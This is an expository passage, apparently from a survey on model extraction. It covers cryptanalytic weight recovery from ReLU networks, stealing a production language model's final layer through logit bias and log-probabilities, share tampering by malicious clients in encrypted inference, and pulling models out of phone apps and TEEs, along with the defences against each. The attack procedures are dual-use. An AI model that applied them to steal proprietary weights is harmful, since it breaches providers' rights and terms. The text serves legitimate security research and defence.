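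Shen and colleagues ran complete attacks of this kind on a range of ReLU networks, including some whose layers widen. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) pursues the same goal for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can meet the other requirements.

There has been less work on defences. Kurian and Aysu proposed "Train to Defend", which they called the first defence against this kind of attack, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) claims to break it.

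### Which services meet the assumptions

A user who runs one of these attacks is honest-but-curious, because the queries, though unusual, are valid as long as the service accepts them. The main question is whether a real service would accept them and return answers precise enough to recover the parameters.

| What the 2020 attack requires | Whether later attacks still require it | Which services provide it |
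|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs, computed to 64-bit precision | Not the label-only attacks | Few, since even BigML rounded its scores to five decimals in 2016 |
| Freedom to send any real numbers | Yes | Some services that accept tables of numbers, but not those that accept only text or ordinary image files |
| Knowledge of the architecture | Not the attack by Shen and colleagues | Open designs, but not most commercial models |
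| ReLU or a similar function with sharp bends | Mostly | Many image classifiers, but not the large language models on sale |

Five decimals can be too few because the user measures slopes by making very small changes to the input. If the user moves x₁ by 10⁻⁶ on the active side of the worked example, the output changes by 6 × 10⁻⁶. After rounding to five decimals, the change appears as 0 or 10⁻⁵, so the user measures a slope of 0 or 10 instead of 6. Larger steps would solve the problem in this example, but in a network with thousands of neurons they would cross other bends.

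The restriction on inputs is harder to get around. A pixel in an ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is about 0.004, which is much too coarse for these attacks. Label-only access makes fine control of the inputs even more important, because the user has to locate the decision boundary precisely without numerical output.

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) slightly relaxes two of the requirements. It attacks networks that use PReLU, a variant of ReLU with a second slope where ReLU is flat, and some of its attacks need only the highest few scores. Carlini and colleagues regarded the sharp bends as the only fundamental requirement of their attack.

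The 2020 attack is particularly relevant to encrypted inference, in which a server computes on data that it can't read and so can't easily reject strange inputs. The designers of these systems often assumed that a model's outputs reveal little about its weights, but the attack disproved this. A user who breaks the protocol can extract some of these models even faster.

### The last layer of a language model

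Large language models meet almost none of these requirements. They take text rather than real numbers as input, contain components that the attacks can't handle, and are far larger than any network extracted this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started from the output end of the model instead of the input end, and recovered only the final layer.

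A language model first turns a prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The final layer then multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix W to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p),

where p is the prompt and g(p) is its hidden vector. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of the open model LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

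Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and a width of two. If its hidden vector is (a, b), its final layer gives "cat" a logit of a, "dog" b, "sat" a + b, and "ran" a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (invisible to the user) | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The third row of logits is twice the first minus the second (for "cat", 2 × 2 − 1 = 3). Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because every hidden vector is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Here it stays at two however many prompts the user tries, which reveals that the hidden width is two.

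In a real model, rounding errors mean that no row is an exact combination of the others, so the user instead calculates the singular values of the stacked logits and looks for a sharp drop. These values measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was right to within one for five of the six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but effectively uses 757 dimensions.

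The logits also reveal the final layer. In the example, the user can write the first two rows as columns, which gives "cat" the pair (2, 1), "dog" (1, 3), "sat" (3, 4) and "ran" (1, −2). This is the true matrix W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The user can't remove that factor, because mixing the hidden numbers in any reversible way and undoing the mixing in the final layer would leave every logit unchanged. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the scale in a ReLU network.

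### Reading the logits through a customer feature

No production service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of confidence scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But it let customers set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the service added to the logit of a chosen token. Customers could use this to make the model more or less likely to write a particular word.

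The user can combine these features to read any logit. Take the first prompt in the example and suppose the API returns the two highest log-probabilities. The top word is "sat", with a logit of 3, while "dog", with a logit of 1, isn't normally in the top two. The user adds 10 to the logit for "dog", which raises it to 11. The API now returns log-probabilities of about −0.0005 for "dog" and −8.0005 for "sat". The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, so the original logit for "dog" is 2 below the one for "sat".

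Differences of this kind are enough for the attack. If each query returns five log-probabilities, the user can compare four new tokens with a reference token. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and a model with a width of 4,096 requires more than 4,096 prompts, or over 100 million queries. Finding the width alone takes a little over four million queries, because the user needs the logits of only slightly more than 4,096 tokens for each prompt. The researchers reduced the number further by biasing the model to repeat a token, so that one query returned scores for several positions in the text.

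They tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

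OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the typical error in the recovered weights was less than 0.001, after allowing for the unknown factor. In comparable tests on open models, a random matrix would have been off by about 0.02.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They also warned other providers whose services were vulnerable. The consent affects how to classify the researchers' conduct, but the attack didn't depend on it, since any customer could have sent the same queries.

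The final layer is a small part of a model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, it has about 410 million weights, or 6 per cent of a model with seven billion. A competitor couldn't run it without the rest, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. The width is more informative, since it often indicates a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

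### A parallel discovery and its uses

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have made the estimate too high. From this they suggested that the model used about seven billion parameters per token.

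This guess is much less certain than the widths in the table. Explaining the gap would take about 500 faulty outputs out of 6,000, and babbage-002's width of 1,536 shows that OpenAI doesn't always choose powers of two. The parameter count is even less certain, since models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to treat the leak as a feature that providers might choose to keep, because it helps customers and auditors check which model a provider is running. The set of logits that a model can produce is nearly unique to that model, so customers can use it as a fingerprint. If the logits change but still fit the old fingerprint, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes completely, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. An auditor could also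 use the fingerprint to check whether a company was secretly selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use.

The fingerprint also reduces the number of queries needed for other kinds of extraction. Once a user has it, working out the scores of all 100,000 tokens for a new prompt takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000. Full scores are useful for training a copy, although the user first has to pay for the queries that recover the fingerprint.

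### How the providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, including removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and stopping customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a feature that repeated the prompt, because that combination offered an even cheaper way to collect scores.

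Separating the two features makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it. A user who sees only the chosen word can still find a logit by binary search. In the example, the model writes "sat" when the user adds 1.9 to the logit for "dog", and "dog" when the user adds 2.1, so the logit for "sat" must be about 2 higher. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Extracting the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct this way would cost about $20,000. A rival company could easily afford that, though it might have no use for the layer.

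Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this extra cost. They thought removing logit bias would be an effective defence, because they knew of no way to recover the full scores without it, but users would lose a useful tool. Carlini and colleagues were more cautious, warning that other settings, such as those that control how randomly a model chooses its words, might also leak logits.

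A provider could instead disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra dimensions filled with random noise to GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768 without materially affecting its predictions. A user could still partly recover the final layer. Designing the model so that its logits no longer have a low rank would prevent the attack completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.

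Like the attacks on small networks, the attack on the production language model needs only an honest-but-curious user, but a provider can block it more easily. For small ReLU networks, the answers themselves can reveal the weights, and even labels can be sufficient if the user controls the inputs precisely enough. The language model attack used a documented feature that isn't needed to generate text, so the provider could change the protocol to forbid the revealing queries without affecting customers who only want text.

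A provider could limit logit-bias queries instead of forbidding them. To find a width of 2,048, a user needs at least 2,048 logits for each prompt, and each query reveals at most five, so the provider could allow only about 400 queries per prompt. But a user could get around this limit by sending the same prompt from several accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to keep a shared record of what all its customers ask, which Carlini and colleagues considered a significant privacy risk. Forbidding the feature outright avoids this problem because the system rejects such queries from every account.

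## Encrypted inference, where breaking the protocol exposes the model

A hospital wants a diagnosis from a company's image classifier but isn't allowed to show outsiders its patients' scans. The company won't hand over the classifier, because the hospital could then stop paying for it. Secure inference, also called private or encrypted inference, is a family of cryptographic methods that let the two compute the prediction together by exchanging disguised numbers. The hospital is supposed to learn nothing about the model beyond the prediction, and the company nothing about the scan.

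In most fast forms of encrypted inference, the user's computer takes part in every layer of the calculation, so a dishonest user can tamper with the calculation as it runs. In an ordinary prediction service, the user only sends an input and waits for the result.

### Computing on numbers that neither side can read

The basic tool is additive secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking parts. Suppose arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so that 121 becomes 21, and the numbers 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. The hospital has the number 7. It picks a random number, 62, and subtracts it from 7, which gives −55, or 45 after adding 100. It keeps 62 and sends 45 to the company. These two numbers are shares of 7 because they add up to 107, which becomes 7. The company learns nothing from 45 alone, since every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

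The company now wants to multiply the hidden 7 by a secret weight, say 3. Delphi, a 2020 protocol that many later ones build on, does this with homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) describes how Delphi moves this slow step into an offline phase, before the hospital has a scan to submit.

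| Phase | Hospital | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Picks 62, encrypts it and sends it | Picks a random 50, computes 3 × 62 − 50 under encryption and returns the result |
| Offline | Decrypts the result and gets 36 | |
| Online | Sends 7 − 62 = 45 | Computes 3 × 45 + 50 = 85 |

The hospital holds 36 and the company holds 85. These add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, or 3 × 7. The hospital can't work out the weight from 36 because the company included its random 50. In general, for a layer with weights W and input x, the hospital ends up with Wr − s and the company with W(x − r) + s, which add up to Wx. Here r is the hospital's random number and s is the company's.

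This works for the linear parts of a network, which only multiply and add, but not for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Applied to each share separately, ReLU leaves 36 unchanged and turns 85, which stands for −15, into 0. The shares then add up to 36 instead of 21.

Delphi therefore handles each ReLU with a garbled circuit. The company writes the function as a set of logic gates and encrypts them, giving each possible bit value a random label. The hospital gets the labels for its own bits through oblivious transfer, which lets it pick one of two labels without learning the other or revealing its choice to the company. It can then run the circuit without seeing the values inside. The circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU, and subtracts a new random number chosen by the hospital. If that number is 8, the company receives 21 − 8 = 13 and the hospital keeps 8. The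 parties repeat these steps for every layer, and then the company sends its last share to the hospital.

Protocols that combine techniques in this way are called hybrid protocols. They are faster than protocols that use one technique throughout, but they give the hospital a share of every intermediate value.

### What the security definitions promise

Designers of these protocols usually prove security against honest-but-curious parties. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the standard definition. A party's view consists of its input, its random numbers and every message it receives. The protocol is secure if an efficient simulator, like the one in covert learning, can convincingly imitate that view from the party's input and output alone. For a hospital H with input x and a company C with model M, this means

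S_H(x, M(x)) ≈ view_H(x, M) and S_C(M) ≈ view_C(x, M)

for every x and M. The symbol ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. The full definition compares the views together with both parties' outputs, which matters when the computation is random. In the example, the company's view includes the number 45. A simulator that knows nothing about the scan can replace it with any random number from 0 to 99, so the real message can't have told the company anything.

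A malicious party may ignore its prescribed input and instructions, so this definition no longer works. Cryptographers instead compare the real protocol with an ideal world, in which both parties give their inputs to a trusted third party who returns the results. A protocol is secure against malicious parties if, for every attacker A on the real protocol, there is an attacker S in the ideal world such that

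ideal_S(x, M) ≈ real_A(x, M),

where each side includes what the attacker ends up with and what the honest party receives. In the ideal world, an attacker can choose an input, see the answer, or quit. A secure protocol therefore gives a cheating hospital no more than these options.

Both definitions allow the hospital to learn the prediction M(x). *SecDTD* (2026), a protocol for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, describes revealing the result as inherent in the task. Neither definition limits how much the hospital can infer about the model from the predictions it receives.

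The hospital can query the model repeatedly. After q queries, a simulator could reproduce everything an honest-but-curious hospital has seen from its q inputs and the q predictions, so the hospital learns as much about the model as it would from an ordinary API with the same answers. The definition also covers every possible input, including those chosen to reveal the most about the model. Security against malicious parties doesn't prevent such queries, because the ideal world allows an attacker to choose any input. Under either kind of protocol, an attacker can therefore solve for the weights of a logistic regression that returns its scores, or train a copy of a model as in Knockoff Nets.

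Encryption takes away defences that require the company to read the queries, such as detectors like PRADA. The company can still limit or charge for queries, and it can design the protocol to restrict the output, for example by having the final step reveal only the winning label. *SecDTD* also mentions differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to the results. These measures have the same drawbacks for honest customers as on an ordinary service.

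### How a client switches off the ReLUs

In *MUSE* (2021), Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a user who breaks the rules of a hybrid protocol can extract the model much more effectively than one who only sends valid queries. They pointed out that ReLUs make a neural network hard to extract. Without them, a network only multiplies and adds, so its answers form a system of linear equations.

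The client (the hospital's side of the protocol) can remove a ReLU by altering its shares. Suppose the value entering the ReLU is y. The client doesn't know y, but if it adds δ to its own share, it adds δ to y as well. If δ is large enough that y + δ is positive, the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged. The client then subtracts δ from its share of the result, so

ReLU(y + δ) − δ = y.

The company can't detect the client's change, because its own share stays the same and the client's altered share looks as random as the correct one.

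This example uses the small network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), without the limit of two digits. The malicious client makes four queries.

| Input | Client adds before the ReLU | Client adds after the ReLU | Value passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | −100 | −1 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 100 | −100 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | −100 | −2 | −6 |
| (0, 0) | −100 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

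With the ReLU gone, the client learns from the first three queries that the whole network computes 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3. In the fourth query, the client forces the ReLU to return 0 and replaces that 0 with a 1, so the answer is the last layer's weight, 3. Dividing 6, −3 and −3 by 3 gives the first layer's weights, 2 and −1, and its offset, −1.

The malicious client controls what enters and leaves each layer, so it can find out how the network splits the scale between its layers, which the network's inputs and outputs alone can't reveal. In a deeper network, it can block all the values entering a layer, insert a 1 in one position, and let only selected neurons through the ReLUs that follow. If it has already recovered the later layers, the output gives it equations for the weights it wants, up to ten per query if the model returns ten logits.

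Srinivasan and colleagues reported that their attack recovered the weights perfectly with 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, the cryptanalytic attack of 2020. The 2020 attack took roughly 24 to 310 queries per parameter, so this range is consistent with the new attack using one query per parameter on the same networks. An encrypted query takes much longer than an ordinary one, so the reduction in time is smaller. More importantly, the new attack doesn't have to search for each neuron's bend, and the work it requires depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of layers.

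### Reading weights from labels alone

*SEEK* showed that returning only the label doesn't stop this attack, even though it gives the client no equations to solve. The client first adjusts the shares until two labels are exactly tied. Almost any change to the values inside the network then determines which of the two is returned, so the client can use the tie to test whether an alteration had any effect.

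Suppose the value entering a ReLU is −1, and the client gradually increases its share. The ReLU returns 0 and the tie holds until the client has added 1. Any further increase changes the output and breaks the tie, so the client learns that the value was −1.

If the value is 2, the client subtracts δ before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The result, ReLU(2 − δ) + δ, stays at 2 until δ exceeds 2. The tie then breaks, and the client again learns the value.

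To turn these readings into weights, the client blocks the previous layer so that only zeros enter the layer it is studying. The value it then reads at a neuron is that neuron's offset. Next it feeds in a single 1, reads the neuron again, and subtracts the offset to get one weight. The client can measure each layer separately, so errors don't build up from layer to layer as they did in the 2020 attack.

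The experiment used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers and 11.7 million parameters. On average, the attack needed 45.8 calls to the model per parameter, and the recovered weights were off by about 0.004 per cent. No black-box attack described in the previous section had recovered the exact weights of a network this large.

But at 45.8 calls per parameter, extracting 11.7 million parameters would take about 536 million calls. At one second each, the calls would take 17 years. The client can measure different layers in parallel, so a thousand connections would reduce this to about six days, but only if the company could serve them all at that speed. Even at Amazon's 2016 price for simple predictions, the calls would cost about $54,000. Someone who wants a working copy of an image classifier would do better to send 100,000 photographs and train on the labels.

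The attack on logits could need far fewer queries. *SEEK* puts the number at the model's parameter count divided by its number of classes. ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes, so in principle about 11,700 queries would be enough. However, *SEEK* gives ten layers as the maximum depth for that attack, and rounding errors could make it fail on deeper networks. Returning only labels therefore helps the provider, though it doesn't rule out extraction.

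### Making the client prove its shares

Srinivasan and colleagues also built Muse, a protocol that stops the client from altering its shares. Muse assumes the client is malicious and the server honest-but-curious. It keeps Delphi's structure and adds a message authentication code, a tag that shows whether someone has changed a number.

The company picks a secret number α. For each protected value x, the two parties hold shares of x and of a tag, αx. A client that wants to add β to x undetected must also add αβ to the tag, but it doesn't know α. Suppose the parties calculate with remainders after division by 101, α is 17, and the client wants to add 20. It must change the tag by 17 × 20 = 340, which leaves a remainder of 37, and it has a one in 101 chance of guessing this. Real protocols replace 101 with a much larger number, such as a 40-bit prime, for which a guess succeeds less than once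 in 500 billion attempts. A wrong guess reveals the cheating.

The client could still give a false share to the garbled circuit, because ordinary oblivious transfer doesn't check what the client asks for. Muse replaces it with conditional disclosure of secrets, which releases the circuit's labels only if the client's input matches its authenticated share.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the protocols on a classifier of small photographs. Muse took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi in both phases, and its offline phase required about 20 times as much communication. Muse's offline phase was still about 21 times faster than that of Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that protects against malicious parties. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. The two papers roughly agree about communication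 but not about computing time.

Almost all of Muse's communication came from the ReLUs, so later researchers focused on them. In *SIMC*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) moved expensive multiplications out of the garbled circuit and found a simpler way to check the client's inputs. Their protocol needed 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. They reported that it even outperformed the best honest-but-curious system of the time.

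Xu and colleagues then used the fact that ReLU(t) equals t multiplied by 1 if t is positive and by 0 otherwise. The parties need a garbled circuit only to check whether t is positive, and they can do the multiplication more efficiently with authenticated shares. This made the circuit about two thirds smaller. Together with faster encrypted arithmetic for the linear layers, it made the protocol 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on several image classifiers.

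These results weaken the usual reason for assuming an honest-but-curious client, that protecting against a malicious one adds too much overhead. But they apply to image classifiers with ReLUs, and research has since turned to transformers, which use other functions that are harder to compute on shares. *SecDTD* and *EncFormer* (2026), another transformer protocol, both assume honest-but-curious parties.

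It is not clear how exposed these newer protocols are. *SEEK* suggests that its attack would also work on functions that are linear over only part of their range, because the client can push values into that part. GELU, which many transformers use, is almost linear for large positive values, so a client might be able to remove it similarly. Transformers also contain steps that the client can't make linear so easily, which an attacker would have to deal with separately.

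Encrypted inference is currently slow enough to hinder extraction. Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first such system tested on a language model with seven billion parameters, took about five minutes to produce each token. At that speed, collecting 100,000 answers of 100 tokens over one connection would take about 95 years. This protects the model only as long as the protocols are too slow for most customers.

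### Other ways to stop tampering

Shuffling the values in each layer before the client receives its shares makes *SEEK*'s attack harder by only a constant factor. A more thorough solution is to keep the client out of the intermediate steps. With fully homomorphic encryption, the client can encrypt its input, send it, and decrypt only the final answer. With one large garbled circuit for the whole network, the client runs the calculation but can't insert changes between layers. Hybrid protocols exist because both approaches are resource-intensive for deep networks.

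*RobPI* (Xue, 2026) considers a client who wants to make the model give a wrong answer rather than to copy it. By interfering with the protocol, this client needed three to eight times fewer queries than with black-box attacks. Xue's defence adds noise to the logits and to values inside the network. It reduced the attack's success rate by about 91.9 per cent and raised the number of queries required more than tenfold. Muse's tags reject altered shares, whereas noise only makes each altered query less informative, so a defence based on noise needs testing against each new attack, including extraction.

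*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) adds a third party who helps with the computation. This allows protection against malicious parties with less overhead, but the hospital and the company must both accept an extra assumption about whom they can trust. Protocols without a helper usually let a cheating party see the result and then quit before the other party gets it. That is a problem when both parties need the result, but it hardly matters to a company that only wants to keep its model secret.

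### When the server is the one who cheats

Muse assumes that the company follows the protocol, but the company could cheat, for example by running a smaller, less accurate model to save money, and the hospital would have no easy way to tell. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reverses Muse's assumptions, with a malicious server and an honest-but-curious client.

Their method needs little extra cryptography. The client makes several copies of each of its inputs, adds public examples whose correct answers it knows, and shuffles everything. If the server gets too many of the public examples wrong, the client knows the model is poor. If copies of the same input receive different answers, the client knows the server has interfered. To cheat undetected, the server must give the same wrong answer to every copy of an input without knowing which inputs are copies.

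For example, a hospital might send 32 scans three times each, along with ten public examples. To falsify the answer for one scan, the server would have to pick out all three copies of it from 106 encrypted inputs. There are 192,920 ways to choose three inputs, and only 32 of them work, so a random choice has about a one in 6,000 chance of succeeding.

Dong and colleagues found that Fusion was 48 times faster than LevioSA, an existing protocol that protected against malicious parties but didn't check the model's accuracy. Fusion took 8.7 minutes to run inference on ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, and the parties exchanged about 10 gigabytes of data.

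Fusion checks the server by running an ordinary honest-but-curious protocol on the mixed inputs. If that protocol is Delphi, a malicious client can still alter its shares and recover the model, because Fusion's checks all protect the client. A company with reason to distrust its customers would be making a serious mistake if it chose Fusion because it was "secure against malicious parties". *Conan* (2026) continues the work on malicious servers, while *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) proposes a protocol for cases where both sides may be dishonest.

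### Which clients will follow the protocol

Srinivasan and colleagues justified Muse's assumptions by comparing the server with its clients. A service has one server, usually run by a company with a reputation to protect. It may have thousands of clients with different computers and motives, many of whom can remain anonymous. Dong and colleagues don't accept that a company's reputation is enough reason to trust its server, but the argument about clients is hard to dispute for a service open to the public.

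An anonymous customer who runs their own client software can alter the shares by changing a few lines of code. The provider can't see the change, and the worst likely penalty is the loss of an account. Breaking the protocol can give the customer a deep network's exact weights instead of an approximate copy, whereas customers of the prediction services of 2016 had nothing to gain by breaking it. A provider with such customers should assume that some of them are malicious.

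The hospital is a more plausible honest-but-curious client. It has signed a contract under its own name, has little use for a stolen classifier, and could lose far more than the price of its predictions if someone discovered the theft. Lindell considers honest-but-curious security adequate when the parties essentially trust each other and mainly want to ensure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere. A hospital and a long-standing supplier may fit this description well.

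Even then, the company needs a way to enforce the contract. Because altered shares look random, the company can't find the tampering in its own records, so an auditor would have to inspect the software on the hospital's computers. The company could also require remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware certifies which program it is running. The company would then be trusting the hardware instead of the hospital. Without either check, it is relying on the hospital's staff and the security of the hospital's network. Even if the hospital complies with the contract, an intruder who gains control of the client software can send altered shares under the hospital's name.

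## Models shipped to phones and other devices

Encrypted inference keeps the model on the company's server. Many app developers instead put the model on the user's phone, where it responds quickly, works without a connection, and doesn't need to send the user's photographs anywhere. The parameters are then stored on hardware the user owns.

A developer who ships a model to a device loses most of the controls that come with an API. If the app works offline, the developer may be unable to log, limit or charge for queries, and may have no account to close.

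### Using the app and looking inside it

A user could copy the model in a bird identification app by showing the app thousands of pictures and training another model on its answers, as in Knockoff Nets. The user could instead look for the parameters in the app's files or the phone's memory. Finding them gives an exact copy without training, though strictly speaking this is stealing a stored model rather than extracting one through its interface.

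Suppose the app's licence forbids reverse engineering and doesn't mention training on the answers.

| What the user does | Protocol rules | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a copy on the app's answers | Keeps them | Keeps it |
| Reads an unencrypted model file in the app's package | Keeps them, because nothing blocks access to the file | Breaks it |
| Takes the parameters from memory after the app decrypts them | Breaks them, because the encryption is there to keep the user out | Breaks it |

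A cryptographer might classify even the third user as honest-but-curious. That term covers a party who studies everything that reaches its own machine, and this user may only have watched the app run without altering it. A developer who relies on encrypting the file is therefore assuming that users won't study what reaches their own devices.

*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, a 2026 review, describes attacks as practical when people study an app on their own device. It casts more doubt on attacks that require controlling another person's inputs to the model.

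### How often developers protect their models

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 apps that ran machine learning models on the phone, and 602 of them (41 per cent) left their models unencrypted. Encryption was least common among the machine learning apps from Google Play, at 26 per cent.

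The researchers then tested the encryption of 82 apps. They could start the machine learning feature in only 29, partly because some of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29. The paper gives this success rate as 66 per cent, although 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. The sample was small and favoured widely used models, so the rate may not hold for encrypted apps in general. But developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, and the 18 recovered models affected 347 apps.

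A thief could save a lot of money this way. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face recognition software, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. Suppliers had no good way to count the devices that used such a licence. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence, including one that 12 companies used. They contacted 12 major vendors about the leaks and heard back from five, two of which said they had no practical way to protect their models.

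Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, searched 63,121 Google Play apps for models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. They found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. They recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, compared with seven for the method from 2020.

In 2020, about 23 per cent of the distinct models on Google Play were encrypted, compared with 1.5 per cent in the newer study. This difference doesn't show that protection has become rarer, because the newer study covered only one format, and apps using that format were already among the least protected in 2020. The newer study also searched for standard file names, so it could have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

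Huang and colleagues proposed that app stores add watermarks to finished models. Watermarks suit this setting, where the thief takes the file itself. Their tool succeeded in 327 of the 403 apps they tried, but when it had no information about a model's labels, it reduced the model's accuracy by up to 12.76 percentage points.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined models built into Apple's operating systems. They found readable parameters in 368 of 1,137 model files, though this count may be somewhat high because their test also accepted some files whose sampled values were all identical. They took many of the files from system software that Apple distributes publicly, so they didn't need to break into a phone.

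Apple doesn't sell these models separately, so reconnaissance is probably a greater risk than lost sales. For example, some of the models filter text messages, and a spammer could test messages on the model file. In one experiment, changes invisible to a reader changed how Apple's Indian-English filter classified 13 of 20 messages.

### Putting part of a network in a protected area

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the device, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are examples. The developer encrypts the model before sending it. The TEE decrypts the model, runs it, and releases only the answers, so the parameters never appear in ordinary memory.

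Trusted execution environments (TEEs) have traditionally had little memory and no easy access to the graphics chip (GPU) that normally speeds up a neural network. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Many designers therefore placed only part of the network in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU. They assumed that the part on the GPU would reveal little more than the model's answers do.

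Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five published designs. Their attacker inserts the exposed parameters into a public network similar to the target, then trains this hybrid on the target's answers to queries, which number less than 1 per cent of the number of training examples. The table shows the accuracy of copies of a ResNet-18 that classifies animals and vehicles. The last column gives the average accuracy over 12 combinations of network and data set, as a multiple of the copies' accuracy when the whole network is in the TEE.

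| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| The ReLUs, with the other layers disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design | 31.40% | 1.23 |
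| The whole network | 19.88% | 1.00 |

The five older designs gave almost no protection. Their developers had trained the whole network on private data before dividing it, so every layer contained some of what the network had learned. The attacker could fill in the missing layers from the public model. Disguising the exposed layers didn't help much either, because the researchers recovered 95 per cent of the disguised weights by comparing them with the public model.

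Putting more of the network in the TEE would help, but the amount needed is hard to predict. When the TEE protected the last layers of one network, running 39 per cent of the computation there was enough for one data set, but another data set required all of it. The four designs with an adjustable share needed, on average, between 82 and 95 per cent of the computation in the TEE to match full protection against copying, which removes most of the benefit of dividing the network.

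### Training the secret part separately

TEESlice divides the network before training. The developer adds small layers, called slices, to a public network and trains only the slices, using the private data. An automatic procedure then removes the least important slices while accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary model. The TEE runs the remaining slices and the ReLUs, which together make up 4.95 per cent of the computation on average. The GPU runs the public layers, whose weights the attacker could download anyway.

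The values that pass between the TEE and the GPU could still reveal the slices, so the TEE hides those values with random masks, much as the hospital does in Delphi. It adds a mask to each value before sending it and removes the mask's effect from the GPU's result. The TEE can also check the GPU's results against a random combination calculated in advance, in case a malicious user falsifies them.

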